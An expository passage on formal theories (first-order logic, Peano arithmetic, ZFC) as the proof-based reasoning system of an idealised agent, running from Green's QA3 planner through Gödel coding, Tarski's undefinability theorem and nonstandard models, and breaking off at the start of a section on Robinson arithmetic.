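# Formal Theories as an Agent's Reasoning System: What It Means to Reason by Proof

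## Formal theories, and an agent that uses one

A formal theory consists of a formal language, a set of axioms in that language, and rules of inference for deriving theorems from the axioms. Logicians devised such theories to define exactly what counts as a mathematical proof. Researchers in artificial intelligence, and later in agent foundations (the mathematical study of idealised decision-makers), used them to describe agents that draw conclusions by finding proofs in a fixed theory. An agent here is a program that chooses an action. In agent foundations the theory is usually Peano arithmetic (PA), which deals with the natural numbers, or Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice (ZFC), in which mathematicians can state and prove nearly all of ordinary mathematics.

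### A robot, a lever and a door

A theory far weaker than PA is enough to illustrate the idea. A robot stands by a door that opens with a lever across the room. The robot can walk to the lever and pull it. Its program plans using the method that McCarthy (1959) proposed in *Programs with Common Sense* and Green (1969) implemented in *Application of Theorem Proving to Problem Solving*.

Green treated each situation of the world as an object, a "state", and each action as a function that takes one state to the next. In the robot's theory, then, s₀ names the starting state, walk(s) is the state that results from walking to the lever in state s, and pull(s) is the state that results from pulling. Three predicates describe a state: AtDoor(s), AtLever(s) and Open(s). The theory has three axioms, where ∀ means "for all" and → means "if … then":

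- D1. AtDoor(s₀)
- D2. ∀s (AtDoor(s) → AtLever(walk(s)))
- D3. ∀s (AtLever(s) → Open(pull(s)))

In English: the robot starts at the door; if it is at the door and walks, it ends up at the lever; if it is at the lever and pulls, the door is open afterwards. The robot's task enters as a conjecture, ∃s Open(s), "there is a state in which the door is open". The program looks for a proof and finds this one:

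| Line | Sentence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AtDoor(s₀) | D1 |
| 2 | AtDoor(s₀) → AtLever(walk(s₀)) | D2, with s₀ for s |
| 3 | AtLever(walk(s₀)) | from 1 and 2 |
| 4 | AtLever(walk(s₀)) → Open(pull(walk(s₀))) | D3, with walk(s₀) for s |
| 5 | Open(pull(walk(s₀))) | from 3 and 4 |
| 6 | ∃s Open(s) | from 5 |

Line 6 gives only the answer yes. The plan is the expression pull(walk(s₀)) in line 5. The inner function applies first, so the robot walks and then pulls.

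Green's program, QA3, needed a way to record that expression because it worked by refutation, assuming the negation of the conjecture and deriving a contradiction. He attached a marker, the "answer literal", to the negated conjecture, which then reads "either the door is not open in s, or s is an answer". Every step that replaces s with something more specific also replaces it inside the marker. For the door, ANSWER(s) becomes ANSWER(pull(s)) when the program uses D3, ANSWER(pull(walk(s))) when it uses D2, and ANSWER(pull(walk(s₀))) when D1 completes the contradiction. Here the program builds the plan from its last action back to its first. Another search strategy might fill it in differently, but Green had already proved that the answer is correct whatever the strategy. His dissertation, *The Application of Theorem Proving to Question-Answering Systems* (1969), describes the general method,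 which finds or constructs an object that meets a stated condition, whereas an ordinary theorem prover would report only that one exists.

QA3 solved McCarthy's puzzle of the monkey and the bananas in the same way. The bananas hang out of reach, and there is a box in the room. QA3's answer was a single nested expression for the state that results from reaching for the bananas, in the state that results from climbing the box, in the state that results from moving the box under the bananas.

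### Theory, proof search and action rule

The robot has three parts that every agent of this kind has. Its *theory* consists of the language, the axioms D1 to D3 and the rules of inference, which together determine which sentences have proofs, whether or not anyone looks for them. Its *proof search* is how the program looks for proofs, including any limit on time or proof length. Its *action rule* turns a theorem the program has found into an action. Here, the program reads the expression from the inside out and sends the commands to the motors. Green's trials with QA3 give good reasons to distinguish these parts, since any one of them can fail while the others work correctly.

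Suppose a lamp is on at the start and the robot must open the door with the lamp still on. If we add only the axiom LampOn(s₀), the robot will find no proof however long it searches, because nothing in D1 to D3 connects the lamp's state before the walk with its state after. Somebody must also add axioms that walking and pulling do not affect the lamp. Green met the same difficulty with a robot that asks for directions at a place b. He had to include in the axiom for asking that the robot is still at b afterward. McCarthy called this the frame problem. It adds computing time as well as axioms, because the program must prove every relevant fact again for each state in a candidate plan.

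The Tower of Hanoi shows how much depends on the search. The puzzle is to move a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without ever placing a larger disc on a smaller one. Several people wrote axioms for it, and QA3 found no solution with many of their versions. With one set of thirteen axioms, the program solved the three-disc puzzle easily. It generated 98 clauses (the form in which it stored sentences), kept 25, and used 13 of those in the proof. Green also mentions that one can "cheat" by leaving out the condition that a move must produce a legal stack. The axioms then wrongly permit illegal moves, but the robot still behaves correctly because QA3 worked backwards from a legal final position and so considered only legal positions. Changing the search strategy would remove that protection.

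The action rule can also fail when the proof is valid. In another of Green's examples, action i takes an automaton from a to either b or c, and the axioms don't determine which. Action j leads from b to the goal, and action k leads there from c. QA3 can prove that the automaton can reach the goal, but its answer is "i then j, or i then k". A rule that executes a list of commands can't use this answer. To fix this, Green added axioms for a test and a conditional operation, which allow the plan "do i; if at b do j, otherwise do k", and made the prover reject clauses with two incompatible answers.

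The conjecture ∃s Open(s) has a related weakness. The robot could prove it from an axiom about a state that none of its actions reach, and the answer would then name that state and contain no plan. Green's alternative formulation avoids this by treating actions as objects too. A function f takes an action and a state and gives the new state, so the robot can try to prove ∃x Open(f(x, s₀)), "there is an action, or a sequence of actions, that leads from the starting state to an open door". This representation is more complex and needs extra axioms for how actions combine into sequences.

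### The vocabulary of first-order logic

The robot's theory is written in first-order logic, where variables range over the objects under discussion (such as states, numbers or sets) but not over properties of those objects. The standard terms are easier to learn with a small theory like this one.

A *language* is a set of symbols with a grammar. A *term* is an expression that stands for an object, such as s₀ or walk(s₀). The term walk(s) stands for an object once s has a value. A *formula* is an expression that expresses a claim, such as AtLever(s) or D2. A *sentence* is a formula in which ∀ or ∃ governs every variable. D2 is a sentence, so it is true or false once its symbols have a meaning. AtLever(s) is not a sentence, because its truth also depends on which state s is.

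An *axiom* is a sentence that the theory assumes without proof. An *axiom schema* is a template that yields one axiom for each way of filling its blank, so a finite description can cover infinitely many axioms. A *rule of inference* permits a step from earlier formulas to a new one. Lines 3 and 5 of the robot's proof use modus ponens, the rule that permits inferring ψ from φ and φ → ψ. (Greek letters stand for arbitrary formulas.) A *proof* is a finite sequence of formulas, each of which is an axiom of the theory, a law of logic, or the result of applying a rule to earlier lines. A *theorem* is a sentence that has a proof, and "the theory proves φ" means that φ is a theorem.

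The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* adds a condition on formal systems that matters for an agent. There must be a mechanical method for deciding whether a given sentence is an axiom and whether a given step obeys a rule. A program can therefore check any purported proof line by line without understanding what the symbols mean, but this does not make proofs easy to find.

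Formulas get their meaning from structures, and a *model* of a theory is a structure in which all its axioms are true. One model of the robot's theory has three states, 0, 1 and 2, and s₀ is 0. The function walk takes 0 to 1, pull takes 1 to 2, and each leaves the other states unchanged. The robot is at the door in state 0 and at the lever in states 1 and 2, and the door is open only in state 2. Another model has a single state, in which the robot is at the door and at the lever at once and the door is open from the beginning. Whoever wrote D1 to D3 did not intend this second model, but the axioms do not exclude it.

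A theory is *consistent* if it does not prove both a sentence and its negation. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence. If a programmer added "the door is never open" to D1, D2 and D3, the theory would still prove that walking and then pulling opens the door, but it would also prove that standing still opens it. What the robot did would depend on which proof its search found first.

A theory is *sound* if all its theorems are true in the intended model, the structure that its users mean to describe. For the robot, this is the actual room. Suppose someone has cut the cable between the lever and the door. D3 is now false of the room, but the theory is still consistent, because the three-state model still exists. The robot finds its proof and pulls the lever, and the door stays shut. Unlike consistency, soundness depends on what the theory describes as well as on the theory itself. Logicians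 also call rules of inference sound if they never lead from true premises to a false conclusion. The rules of first-order logic are sound in this sense, so any proof of a false theorem uses at least one false axiom.

### Two meanings of "complete"

Because the rules preserve truth, every theorem is true in every model of the axioms. Kurt Gödel's *completeness theorem* is the converse, that a first-order theory proves every sentence that is true in all its models. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* combines the two results by stating that an argument has a derivation if and only if it is valid.

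When an agent fails to find a proof, this gives a test of whether the axioms or the search is at fault. In the lamp example, the three-state model can have the lamp on in state 0 and off in states 1 and 2. All the axioms hold, including LampOn(s₀), but the lamp is off when the door opens. The desired sentence is false in this model, so it has no proof. A faster computer would not help, because the robot needs another axiom. If a sentence holds in every model of the axioms, a proof exists and the search has failed to find it.

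Logicians also call a theory *complete* in a different sense, when for each sentence of its language it proves either that sentence or its negation. The robot's theory is incomplete in this sense. The sentence Open(s₀), "the door is open at the start", is false in the three-state model and true in the one-state model, so the theory proves neither it nor its negation. This doesn't conflict with Gödel's completeness theorem, which concerns only sentences that are true in all models of a theory. The robot's designer could settle whether the door starts open by adding an axiom. PA and ZFC are also incomplete, but adding an axiom to either would not make it complete.

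### The axioms of Peano arithmetic

The language of PA has a constant 0, a function S for "successor" (the next number), the operations + and ·, and the equality sign. The numbers one and two are S0 and SS0. The axioms are:

- P1. ∀x ¬(Sx = 0)
- P2. ∀x ∀y (Sx = Sy → x = y)
- P3. ∀x (x + 0 = x)
- P4. ∀x ∀y (x + Sy = S(x + y))
- P5. ∀x (x · 0 = 0)
- P6. ∀x ∀y (x · Sy = (x · y) + x)
- Induction schema: (φ(0) ∧ ∀x (φ(x) → φ(Sx))) → ∀x φ(x), for every formula φ(x) of the language

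Here ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". According to P1 and P2, zero is not the successor of any number, and different numbers have different successors. P3 and P4 define addition step by step, and P5 and P6 do the same for multiplication. The schema contributes infinitely many axioms, one for each formula φ, but checking whether a given sentence is one of them is a routine mechanical task, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. The theory's intended model, called the *standard model*, is the ordinary natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on.

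A proof in PA looks much like the robot's. This one establishes that 1 + 1 = 2:

| Line | Sentence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ∀x ∀y (x + Sy = S(x + y)) | P4 |
| 2 | S0 + S0 = S(S0 + 0) | from 1, with S0 for x and 0 for y |
| 3 | ∀x (x + 0 = x) | P3 |
| 4 | S0 + 0 = S0 | from 3, with S0 for x |
| 5 | S(S0 + 0) = SS0 | from 4, since equal numbers have equal successors |
| 6 | S0 + S0 = SS0 | from 2 and 5, by the laws of equality |

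The proof does not use induction. P3 and P4 are enough to prove any sum of two particular numbers, and the proof is in effect a record of the calculation. Induction becomes necessary for general statements such as ∀x (0 + x = x), which looks like P3 but has the zero on the other side. P3 and P4 prove 0 + S0 = S0, 0 + SS0 = SS0 and every other particular case, but P1 to P6 alone do not prove the general sentence. To prove it by induction, take φ(x) to be 0 + x = x. Then φ(0) is 0 + 0 = 0, an instance of P3. If 0 + x = x, then 0 + Sx = S(0 + x) = Sx, by P4 and the assumption. Both conditions of the schema hold, so ∀x (0 + x = x) follows. An agent that had only P1 to P6 could calculate any sum of particular numbers but could not prove some basic general laws of addition.

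### The axioms of ZFC

The language of ZFC is even sparser. Besides the logical symbols and equality it has one symbol, ∈, for "is a member of", and all its objects are sets. In words, the axioms are:

- Extensionality: sets with the same members are the same set.
- Pairing: for any a and b there is a set whose members are exactly a and b.
- Union: for any set of sets there is a set that contains exactly the members of its members.
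- Power set: for any set there is a set of all its subsets.
- Infinity: there is a set that contains the empty set and that contains, along with each member x, the set x ∪ {x}, which is x with x itself added as a member.
- Separation, a schema: for any set and any condition that the language can express, there is a set of exactly those members that meet the condition.
- Replacement, a schema: if a formula assigns exactly one object to each member of a set, there is a set of the objects so assigned.
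- Regularity: every non-empty set has a member with which it shares no member. In particular, no set is a member of itself.
- Choice: for any set of non-empty sets there is a function that picks one member from each.

The list varies slightly between textbooks because some of these axioms follow from others. The axioms don't mention numbers, but sets can represent them. Following the construction used in the axiom of infinity, the empty set serves as 0 and x ∪ {x} as the successor of x. With suitable definitions of addition and multiplication, the axioms of PA become theorems about these sets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes ZFC as more than sufficient for deriving all ordinary mathematics, which makes it attractive to anyone who wants an agent to reason in a single theory.

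### From planning programs to agent foundations

McCarthy presented his paper in November 1958 at a symposium at the National Physical Laboratory in Teddington, England. It proposed the "advice taker", which McCarthy and Minsky described in a Massachusetts Institute of Technology progress report as a way of instructing a computer in declarative as well as imperative sentences. A decade later, at the Stanford Research Institute, Green was trying out QA3 on a real robot, an armless cart with a television camera and a range-finder, which could move things only by pushing them. The version that agent foundations took up dates from 2010, when Vladimir Nesov published the post *Notion of Preference in Ambient Control*. The wiki entry *Ambient decision theory* lists it among the posts on a variant of updateless decision theory (a theory of choice in which the agent does not first narrow its view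 to what it has observed). The variant uses first-order logic instead of the original's unspecified "mathematical intuition module".

Nesov starts from a theory such as ZFC or PA and adds definitions of two new constants, A for the action the agent actually takes and O for the outcome that actually results. Logicians call this an extension by definitions. The extended theory has new theorems that contain the new symbols, but no new theorems in the old language. The agent looks for proofs of sentences such as "if A = 1 then O = 10000" and chooses among the actions those sentences mention. Nesov later replaces O with U, the outcome's utility, a number that measures how good it is.

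In D1 to D3, walking and pulling are functions that the theory can apply to any state, and no axiom refers to the program that Green's robot uses to search for the plan. In Nesov's construction, the definition of A comes from the agent's own program, which includes the proof search, so the theory describes the procedure that searches for proofs in it.

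## Which concepts an agent can express in its theory

PA has no symbols for programs, actions or proofs. To describe an agent in PA, one has to translate phrases such as "the number that this program returns" into statements about 0, S, + and ·. Most of the technique comes from Gödel's 1931 paper on his incompleteness theorems.

### Relations and functions in the language of arithmetic

A formula *expresses* a relation if it is true in the standard model for exactly those numbers that stand in the relation. The textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* begins with "x is less than y", which the formula ∃z (x + Sz = y) expresses. Since Sz is never 0, the formula is true exactly when adding some positive number to x gives y. Other relations follow from this one (∨ means "or"):

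| Abbreviation | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| x < y | ∃z (x + Sz = y) | x is less than y |
| x ∣ y | ∃z (x · z = y) | x divides y |
| Prime(x) | S0 < x ∧ ∀y (y ∣ x → (y = S0 ∨ y = x)) | x is prime |
| Rem(a, d, r) | r < d ∧ ∃q (a = (d · q) + r) | r is the remainder of a divided by d |

The abbreviations are only for human readers. In the language of PA, Prime(x) is written ∃z (S0 + Sz = x) ∧ ∀y (∃z (y · z = x) → (y = S0 ∨ y = x)). We can use it to write general claims such as "there are infinitely many primes", which becomes ∀x ∃y (x < y ∧ Prime(y)), meaning that every number has a prime above it.

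Whether a formula expresses a relation depends on the standard model, not on the axioms. An agent with no axioms could still formulate the claim about primes, though it could not prove it. Logicians use *represent* for the stronger condition that the theory also proves every correct instance of the formula and refutes every incorrect one.

Some functions are easy to express. The formula y = x · x is true exactly when y is the square of x. The factorial, the product of all numbers from 1 to x, is much harder. It is usually defined by recursion: the factorial of 0 is 1, and the factorial of n + 1 is n + 1 times the factorial of n. To calculate the factorial of 3, we go through the sequence 1, 1, 2, 6, and for larger numbers the sequence is longer. But a formula has a fixed number of variables, and each variable in PA stands for one number, so we need a way to encode a sequence of any length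 in a fixed number of numbers.

### Coding a sequence with two numbers

Gödel's *beta function* does this with two numbers, a and b. The value β(a, b, i) is the remainder of a divided by 1 + (i + 1)b. If a and b stay fixed while i runs through 0, 1, 2 and so on, the remainders form a sequence. For a = 1521 and b = 6 it begins like this:

| i | Divisor, 1 + (i + 1) · 6 | Division | β(1521, 6, i) |
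|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 1521 = 7 · 217 + 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 13 | 1521 = 13 · 117 + 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 19 | 1521 = 19 · 80 + 1 | 1 |

The numbers 1521 and 6 therefore code the sequence 2, 0, 1. The remainders continue (the next is 21), so anyone using the code must also give the length of the sequence. In the language of PA, "β(a, b, i) = r" is short for Rem(a, S(Si · b), r).

Every finite sequence has such a code, and the Open Logic Project's *The Beta Function Lemma* shows how to construct one. For a sequence k₀, k₁, …, kₙ, let j be the largest of the numbers n, k₀ + 1, …, kₙ + 1, and let b be the least common multiple of 1, 2, …, j. For the sequence 2, 0, 1, j = 3 and b = 6. Each divisor is then larger than the remainder it has to leave.

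No two of the divisors have a common factor above 1. Suppose a prime p divided both 1 + (i + 1)b and 1 + (k + 1)b, for different i and k. Then p would also divide their difference, (i − k)b. It cannot divide b, because then dividing 1 + (i + 1)b by p would leave remainder 1. So p divides i − k, and is therefore at most n, which is at most j. But b is a multiple of every number from 1 to j, so p divides b, a contradiction.

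The Chinese remainder theorem guarantees that a suitable a exists, because if no two divisors have a common factor above 1, some number leaves whatever remainders we choose. The product of 7, 13 and 19 is 1729, and 1521 is the only number below 1729 that leaves the remainders 2, 0 and 1.

More convenient ways to code sequences tend to need operations, such as taking powers, that the language of PA lacks. Mathlib, the mathematical library of the proof-checking program Lean, already had functions for coding lists as numbers. Its contributors added Gödel's function separately, in *Gödel's Beta Function Lemma*, because they could more easily prove that it is definable in arithmetic.

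The following formula expresses "y is the factorial of x":

∃a ∃b (β(a, b, 0) = 1 ∧ ∀i (i < x → β(a, b, Si) = Si · β(a, b, i)) ∧ β(a, b, x) = y)

A number y is the factorial of x if there is a sequence that starts with 1, in which each later entry is its position times the previous entry, and whose entry at position x is y. The same pattern defines powers and any other function with a recursive definition. *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* uses it to show that the language of PA can express every computable function. Composition, recursion, and searching for the least number that meets a condition are enough to build all of these functions from a few trivial ones. Composition and search translate into formulas almost word for word, and the beta function makes it possible to translate recursion.

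### Formulas and proofs as numbers

A formula is a finite sequence of symbols, so a number can code it as well. *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* follows Gödel's own scheme in its chapter on incompleteness. Each symbol gets a number (1 for 0, 2 for the successor symbol, 3 for +, 4 for multiplication, 5 for =, and so on), and these numbers become the exponents of successive primes. The sentence 0 = 0 has the symbol numbers 1, 5, 1, so its code, called its *Gödel number*, is 2¹ · 3⁵ · 5¹ = 2430. Logicians write ⌜φ⌝ for the numeral of the Gödel number of φ, so ⌜0 = 0⌝ is 0 with 2430 successor symbols in front of it.

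Because each number has only one factorisation into primes, anyone can recover the formula from its code. A proof is a finite sequence of formulas and is coded the same way, with the Gödel numbers of its lines as exponents. Even a sequence containing only the line 0 = 0 has the code 2²⁴³⁰, a number with 732 digits. An agent never needs to write such a number out in full, since the purpose of the coding is to turn properties of formulas into properties of numbers.

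In the textbook's scheme, for instance, a number codes a variable if and only if it equals 2 to the power 12 + 2y for some y. The formula that expresses this uses only arithmetic. The language of PA can express every computable relation, meaning every relation that a program can check. A program can check whether a sequence of formulas is a proof from the axioms of PA, so some formula Proof(x, y) expresses "x codes a proof in PA of the sentence that y codes". The *provability predicate* of PA is the formula ∃x Proof(x, y), abbreviated Prov(y), which expresses that the sentence coded by y has a proof in PA.

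### A formula for a program's output

A program also goes through a sequence when it runs, the sequence of its states. Consider a program whose memory holds a single number. It starts with 2, replaces 2 with 0, replaces 0 with 1, and halts when it reaches 1, which it returns as its output. Let Step(u, v) be short for (u = 2 ∧ v = 0) ∨ (u = 0 ∧ v = 1). The sentence "this program halts with output 1" then becomes:

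∃a ∃b ∃n (β(a, b, 0) = 2 ∧ ∀i (i < n → Step(β(a, b, i), β(a, b, Si))) ∧ β(a, b, n) = 1)

The sentence is true because a = 1521, b = 6 and n = 2 satisfy it. Those numbers code the program's entire history, which is 2, 0, 1.

The state of a realistic program includes its current position in the program and everything in its memory. A pairing function encodes two numbers x and y as one. For instance, ½(x + y)(x + y + 1) + x turns 3 and 4 into 31. Repeated pairing, or the beta function, can encode a whole state as one number. The program's text is a finite string, so it can be encoded as a number too. A computer can check whether the program with code p moves from state u to state v in one step, so a formula with the variables p, u and v can express this. Replacing Step(u, v) above with this formula, and using similar formulas for the starting state and the halting states, gives a formula Out(p,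 y) that expresses "program p halts with output y". Because p is a variable, this one formula covers all programs, including the agent's own.

The language can also express questions that no program can answer in general. The sentence ∃y Out(p, y) is true exactly when p halts, and Turing proved that no program can decide this for every p. Another example in the textbook is the Busy Beaver function, which gives the largest number of strokes that a Turing machine with n states can print on a blank tape before it halts. No program computes this function, but it is easy to define using a formula for a machine's output. Its value at n is k if some machine with n states halts after printing k strokes and none halts after printing more.

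### Defining the agent's action and utility

An agent's program has a code number g, and the program that computes the utility has a code number h. The axiom Out(g, A) then defines Nesov's constant A, and Out(h, U) defines U. If the world's program runs the agent's program and returns 10 when the result is 1, the agent can now consider the sentence A = 1 → U = 10. Without the new symbols it would have to consider this one:

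∀x ∀y ((Out(g, x) ∧ Out(h, y)) → (x = 1 → y = 10))

Adding the definition "a bachelor is an unmarried man" yields the theorem that all bachelors are unmarried, but nothing new about men or marriage. Similarly, the axioms for A and U add no theorems in the old language if the old theory proves that exactly one number satisfies each defining formula.

The completeness theorem gives a short proof. Suppose the old theory does not prove some sentence θ of its language. Then it has a model in which θ is false. Exactly one object in that model satisfies Out(g, x), so we can let A name it, and we can do the same for U. The model now also satisfies the new axioms, and θ is still false in it, so the extended theory does not prove θ either. Any new theorem that contains A also has an equivalent in the old language, just as A = 1 → U = 10 is equivalent to the long sentence above.

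To meet the condition about exactly one number, PA must prove that the agent's program has at most one output and that it has at least one. PA can prove the first by induction on the number of steps, since a program's state determines its next state. The second is false if the program runs forever, and the axiom Out(g, A) would then imply the false sentence ∃x Out(g, x), which belongs to the old language. If the agent's proof search has a limit, its program halts, and the record of the run yields a proof that there is an output. If the program may not halt, the designer can define A as the program's output if there is one, and 0 otherwise.

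The agent's program needs the axiom for A in order to search for proofs from it, but the axiom contains the number g, which is calculated from the program's own text. This is circular, and a program's text cannot include a full copy of itself along with other instructions. It can include a procedure for reconstructing itself, as programs that print their own source code do. The agent can then calculate g and assemble the axiom when it runs.

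Neither definition has to mention the output of a program. Any formula will do, provided that the theory proves that exactly one number satisfies it. Suppose the agent's task is to output the code of a program that never halts, with utility 1 for success and 0 for failure. The following axiom defines the utility:

(U = 1 ∧ ¬∃y Out(A, y)) ∨ (U = 0 ∧ ∃y Out(A, y))

No program can compute this utility for every possible A. The definition is still unambiguous, and the agent can try to prove things about U without computing it. This is easy for some choices of A. For example, PA proves that a simple endless loop never halts.

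### Definitions in ZFC

In PA, U can only be a natural number. Fractions can be coded as pairs of natural numbers. PA can also describe particular real numbers. For example, the formula m · m < 2 · n · n picks out the positive fractions m/n below √2, and it can stand in for √2. But there are more real numbers than natural numbers, so no coding assigns a different natural number to each real. A variable of PA therefore cannot range over all real numbers, and a general claim about them has no direct translation.

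In ZFC the variables range over sets, and sets can play the part of almost any mathematical object. The definitions build on one another:

- The ordered pair (a, b) is the set {{a}, {a, b}}, from which one can tell which member comes first.
- A function is a set of ordered pairs in which no two pairs have the same first member and different second members.
- A sequence is a function on the natural numbers, or on the numbers below some n, so a sequence needs no code.
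- A real number is a set of fractions, those that lie below it. √2 is the set of all negative fractions, 0, and the positive fractions m/n with m · m < 2 · n · n.
- A probability space consists of a set Ω of possible outcomes, a set of subsets of Ω called events, and a function that assigns each event a real number from 0 to 1.

In a probability space, the events must include Ω, the complement of each event, and the union of any sequence of events. The probability function must assign 1 to Ω, and the probability of the union of any sequence of non-overlapping events must be the sum of their probabilities. All of these conditions can be written as formulas about sets.

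An agent that bets on an endless series of coin tosses can reason about them in ZFC, where one outcome is a function from the natural numbers to {0, 1} and Ω is the set of all such functions. The statement "the proportion of heads approaches one half" defines a subset of Ω, which has probability 1 if the coin is fair. The agent's U can then be an expected value, which is a real number. Designers who want an agent to reason about physical laws can define the equations of those laws in the same way. They can approximate much of this in PA with fractions and programs, but each translation adds work for the designer and makes the agent's proofs longer.

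### Why no theory can define its own truth

An agent that relies on proofs might try to express the thought "every sentence I can prove is true". PA can express "has a proof" with the formula Prov. The whole thought also requires a formula True(x) that is true of exactly the Gödel numbers of true sentences. Alfred Tarski proved in 1933 that there is no such formula.

The proof needs a sentence that refers to itself, and *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* first constructs one in English. We can apply a predicate to its own quotation, as in: "is made of stone" is made of stone. Call the result the *diagonalization* of the predicate. Now take the predicate "has a diagonalization that is not true" and diagonalize it:

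"has a diagonalization that is not true" has a diagonalization that is not true.

This sentence is about the diagonalization of the quoted predicate, which is the sentence itself. So it is true exactly if it is not true. In arithmetic, Gödel numbers replace quotation marks:

1. Suppose the formula True(x) exists.
2. The diagonalization of a formula F(x) is the sentence F(⌜F⌝), which results from putting the numeral of the formula's own Gödel number in place of x. A program can carry this out, so a formula Diag(x, y) expresses "y codes the diagonalization of the formula that x codes".
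3. Let F(x) be the formula ∃y (Diag(x, y) ∧ ¬True(y)), and let G be its diagonalization, F(⌜F⌝).
4. By the definition of F, the sentence G is true exactly if True does not hold of the code of F's diagonalization. That diagonalization is G. So G is true exactly if True(⌜G⌝) is false.
5. By the assumption in step 1, True(⌜G⌝) is false exactly if G is not true. So G is true exactly if it is not true, which is impossible.

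If we replace True with Prov in step 3, we get a sentence that is true exactly if PA does not prove it. This is not a contradiction, but it means that truth and provability in PA are different properties.

A designer can add a new symbol True to the agent's language, with an axiom True(⌜φ⌝) ↔ φ for every sentence φ of the old language (↔ means "if and only if"). These axioms introduce no inconsistency, but they give the agent a truth predicate only for its old language, not for the new one that includes True. Extending the axioms to sentences that contain True would not get round Tarski's theorem, because the argument above would then work inside the theory and make the axioms inconsistent.

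A stronger theory such as ZFC has the same limitation for its own language. In ZFC the natural numbers form a set, so one can define "true of the natural numbers" by recursion on how sentences are built up. An agent that uses ZFC can therefore express, and even prove, that all theorems of PA are true. It cannot express the same claim about ZFC, because Tarski's argument also applies to the language of set theory. It can still express the claim for one sentence φ at a time, as Prov(⌜φ⌝) → φ, where Prov means provability in ZFC. Other proposals give up exact truth and have the agent assign probabilities to sentences.

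### Numbers that the axioms do not exclude

Tarski's theorem concerns what a formula can express when its symbols have their intended meaning. The axioms also fail to fix that meaning. The robot's axioms D1 to D3 had an unintended model in which the door was open from the start, but the designer could have excluded it with one more axiom. PA has unintended models that no further first-order axioms can exclude without also excluding the natural numbers.

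The reason is the *compactness theorem*: if every finite part of a set of sentences has a model, the whole set has a model. This follows from the completeness theorem, by which a set of sentences with no model proves a contradiction. The proof uses only finitely many of those sentences, so that finite part has no model either.

We can add to PA a new constant c and the infinitely many axioms 0 < c, S0 < c, SS0 < c and so on. Any finite part of this theory has a model, namely the ordinary natural numbers with c as a number large enough to satisfy the finitely many axioms that mention it. By compactness, the whole theory has a model, in which c is greater than every ordinary natural number. Logicians call this a *nonstandard model*. Burgess (2012), in *Nonstandard Models*, starts from *all* true sentences of arithmetic instead of the axioms of PA, and a nonstandard model still follows easily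 from compactness. Even if an agent somehow had every arithmetical truth as an axiom, its theory would still have nonstandard models. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Nonstandard Models* concludes that true arithmetic does not determine what the arithmetical terms mean.

*Tennenbaum's Theorem* notes that the ordinary numbers come first in every nonstandard model, followed by the nonstandard ones. The element c has a successor c + 1 and a predecessor c − 1, because PA proves that every number except 0 has a predecessor. One can go down from c through c − 1, c − 2 and so on without reaching 0. The induction schema does not rule this out, because it applies only to formulas of the language, and no formula picks out exactly the ordinary numbers in the model. If one did, every element would be ordinary by induction, since 0 is ordinary and so is the successor of any ordinary number.

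The important case for an agent is "program p halts". The formula for this requires a history of some length n, which may be nonstandard in a nonstandard model. Suppose p runs forever but PA does not prove that it does. By the completeness theorem, PA has a model in which p halts. It halts there after a nonstandard number of steps, because for each ordinary number PA proves that p is still running after that many steps. The axioms therefore do not force the formula to mean what the designer intended, which is that p halts after finitely many steps.

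The same difficulty arises outside arithmetic. *Compactness for predicate logic*, a lecture from the Technical University of Munich, shows that a first-order sentence with a model of n objects for every n above 1 also has an infinite model. To prove this, one can add, for each n, a sentence that requires at least n objects. Every finite part of the resulting set has a model, so by compactness the whole set has a model, which must be infinite. So no first-order sentence is true in all finite structures and false in all infinite ones. ZFC defines a finite set as one whose members correspond one to one with the numbers below some natural number. This definition is correct if "natural number" has its intended meaning. But if ZFC is consistent, it also has models with nonstandard natural numbers, in which some sets that satisfy the definition are infinite.

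Using computability to single out the ordinary numbers is circular. By Tennenbaum's theorem, no countable nonstandard model of PA has computable addition, so we could say that we mean the model with computable addition. But "computable" means "computable in finitely many steps", which uses the concept we are trying to explain. If an agent expressed this condition in its own theory, the theory would still have models in which "finitely many" includes nonstandard numbers.

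### Second-order logic and its cost

A common reply is that the fault lies with first-order logic. Second-order logic has variables for properties as well as for objects, so a single axiom can replace the induction schema:

∀P ((P(0) ∧ ∀x (P(x) → P(Sx))) → ∀x P(x))

Under *full semantics*, P ranges over all sets of objects in the model, whether or not a formula defines them. One of these is the set of objects reachable from 0 by finitely many steps of S. It contains 0 and the successor of each of its members, so by the axiom it contains every object in the model, and there are no nonstandard elements. All models of the second-order axioms therefore have the same structure as the natural numbers. *Incompleteness and Computability* (Zach, 2025) describes second-order logic as strong enough to characterise arithmetical truth. For every sentence of arithmetic, either the sentence or its negation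 follows from the second-order axioms.

Here, a sentence "follows" from the axioms if it is true in every model of them, but an agent needs proofs. Under full semantics, no sound proof system with mechanically checkable proofs can prove everything that follows. One way to show this uses Tarski's theorem that no formula in the language of PA defines arithmetical truth. Let D be the conjunction of P1 to P6 and the second-order induction axiom. A sentence φ of arithmetic is true exactly if D → φ is true in every structure. Suppose a sound proof system with mechanically checkable proofs proved every second-order sentence that is true in every structure. Then φ would be true exactly if D → φ had a proof. Since a program could check the proofs, a formula in the language of PA could express "some number codes a proof of D → φ". That formula would define arithmetical truth, contradicting Tarski's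 theorem.

An agent can still reason with second-order axioms and a proof system that is sound but incomplete. Such systems include principles for inferring that particular properties exist. Leon Henkin gave them a different semantics, in which each model specifies which properties P ranges over. The proof systems are complete under this semantics, but compactness holds again, so the axioms again have nonstandard models. The agent's program would find the same proofs under either semantics.

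Defenders of full semantics can answer that it at least captures what the designer means by "finite". Critics reply that it does so by relying on the idea of *all* sets of objects, which is no easier to make precise than "finite". The two sides disagree about what the symbols mean to the people who write and read the axioms. Their disagreement does not affect the agent's conclusions, which depend only on the axioms and rules its proof search can use.

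## What the theory can prove, and which truths it misses

PA proves the result of every calculation that finishes, including the agent's own run. But some programs run forever and PA cannot prove that they do. The same is true of every other consistent theory that includes basic arithmetic and whose axioms a program can recognise.

### Robinson arithmetic

Proving the results of finished calculations takes very few axioms. Robinson arithmetic, or Q, consists of P1 to P6 and one further axiom in place of the induction schema:

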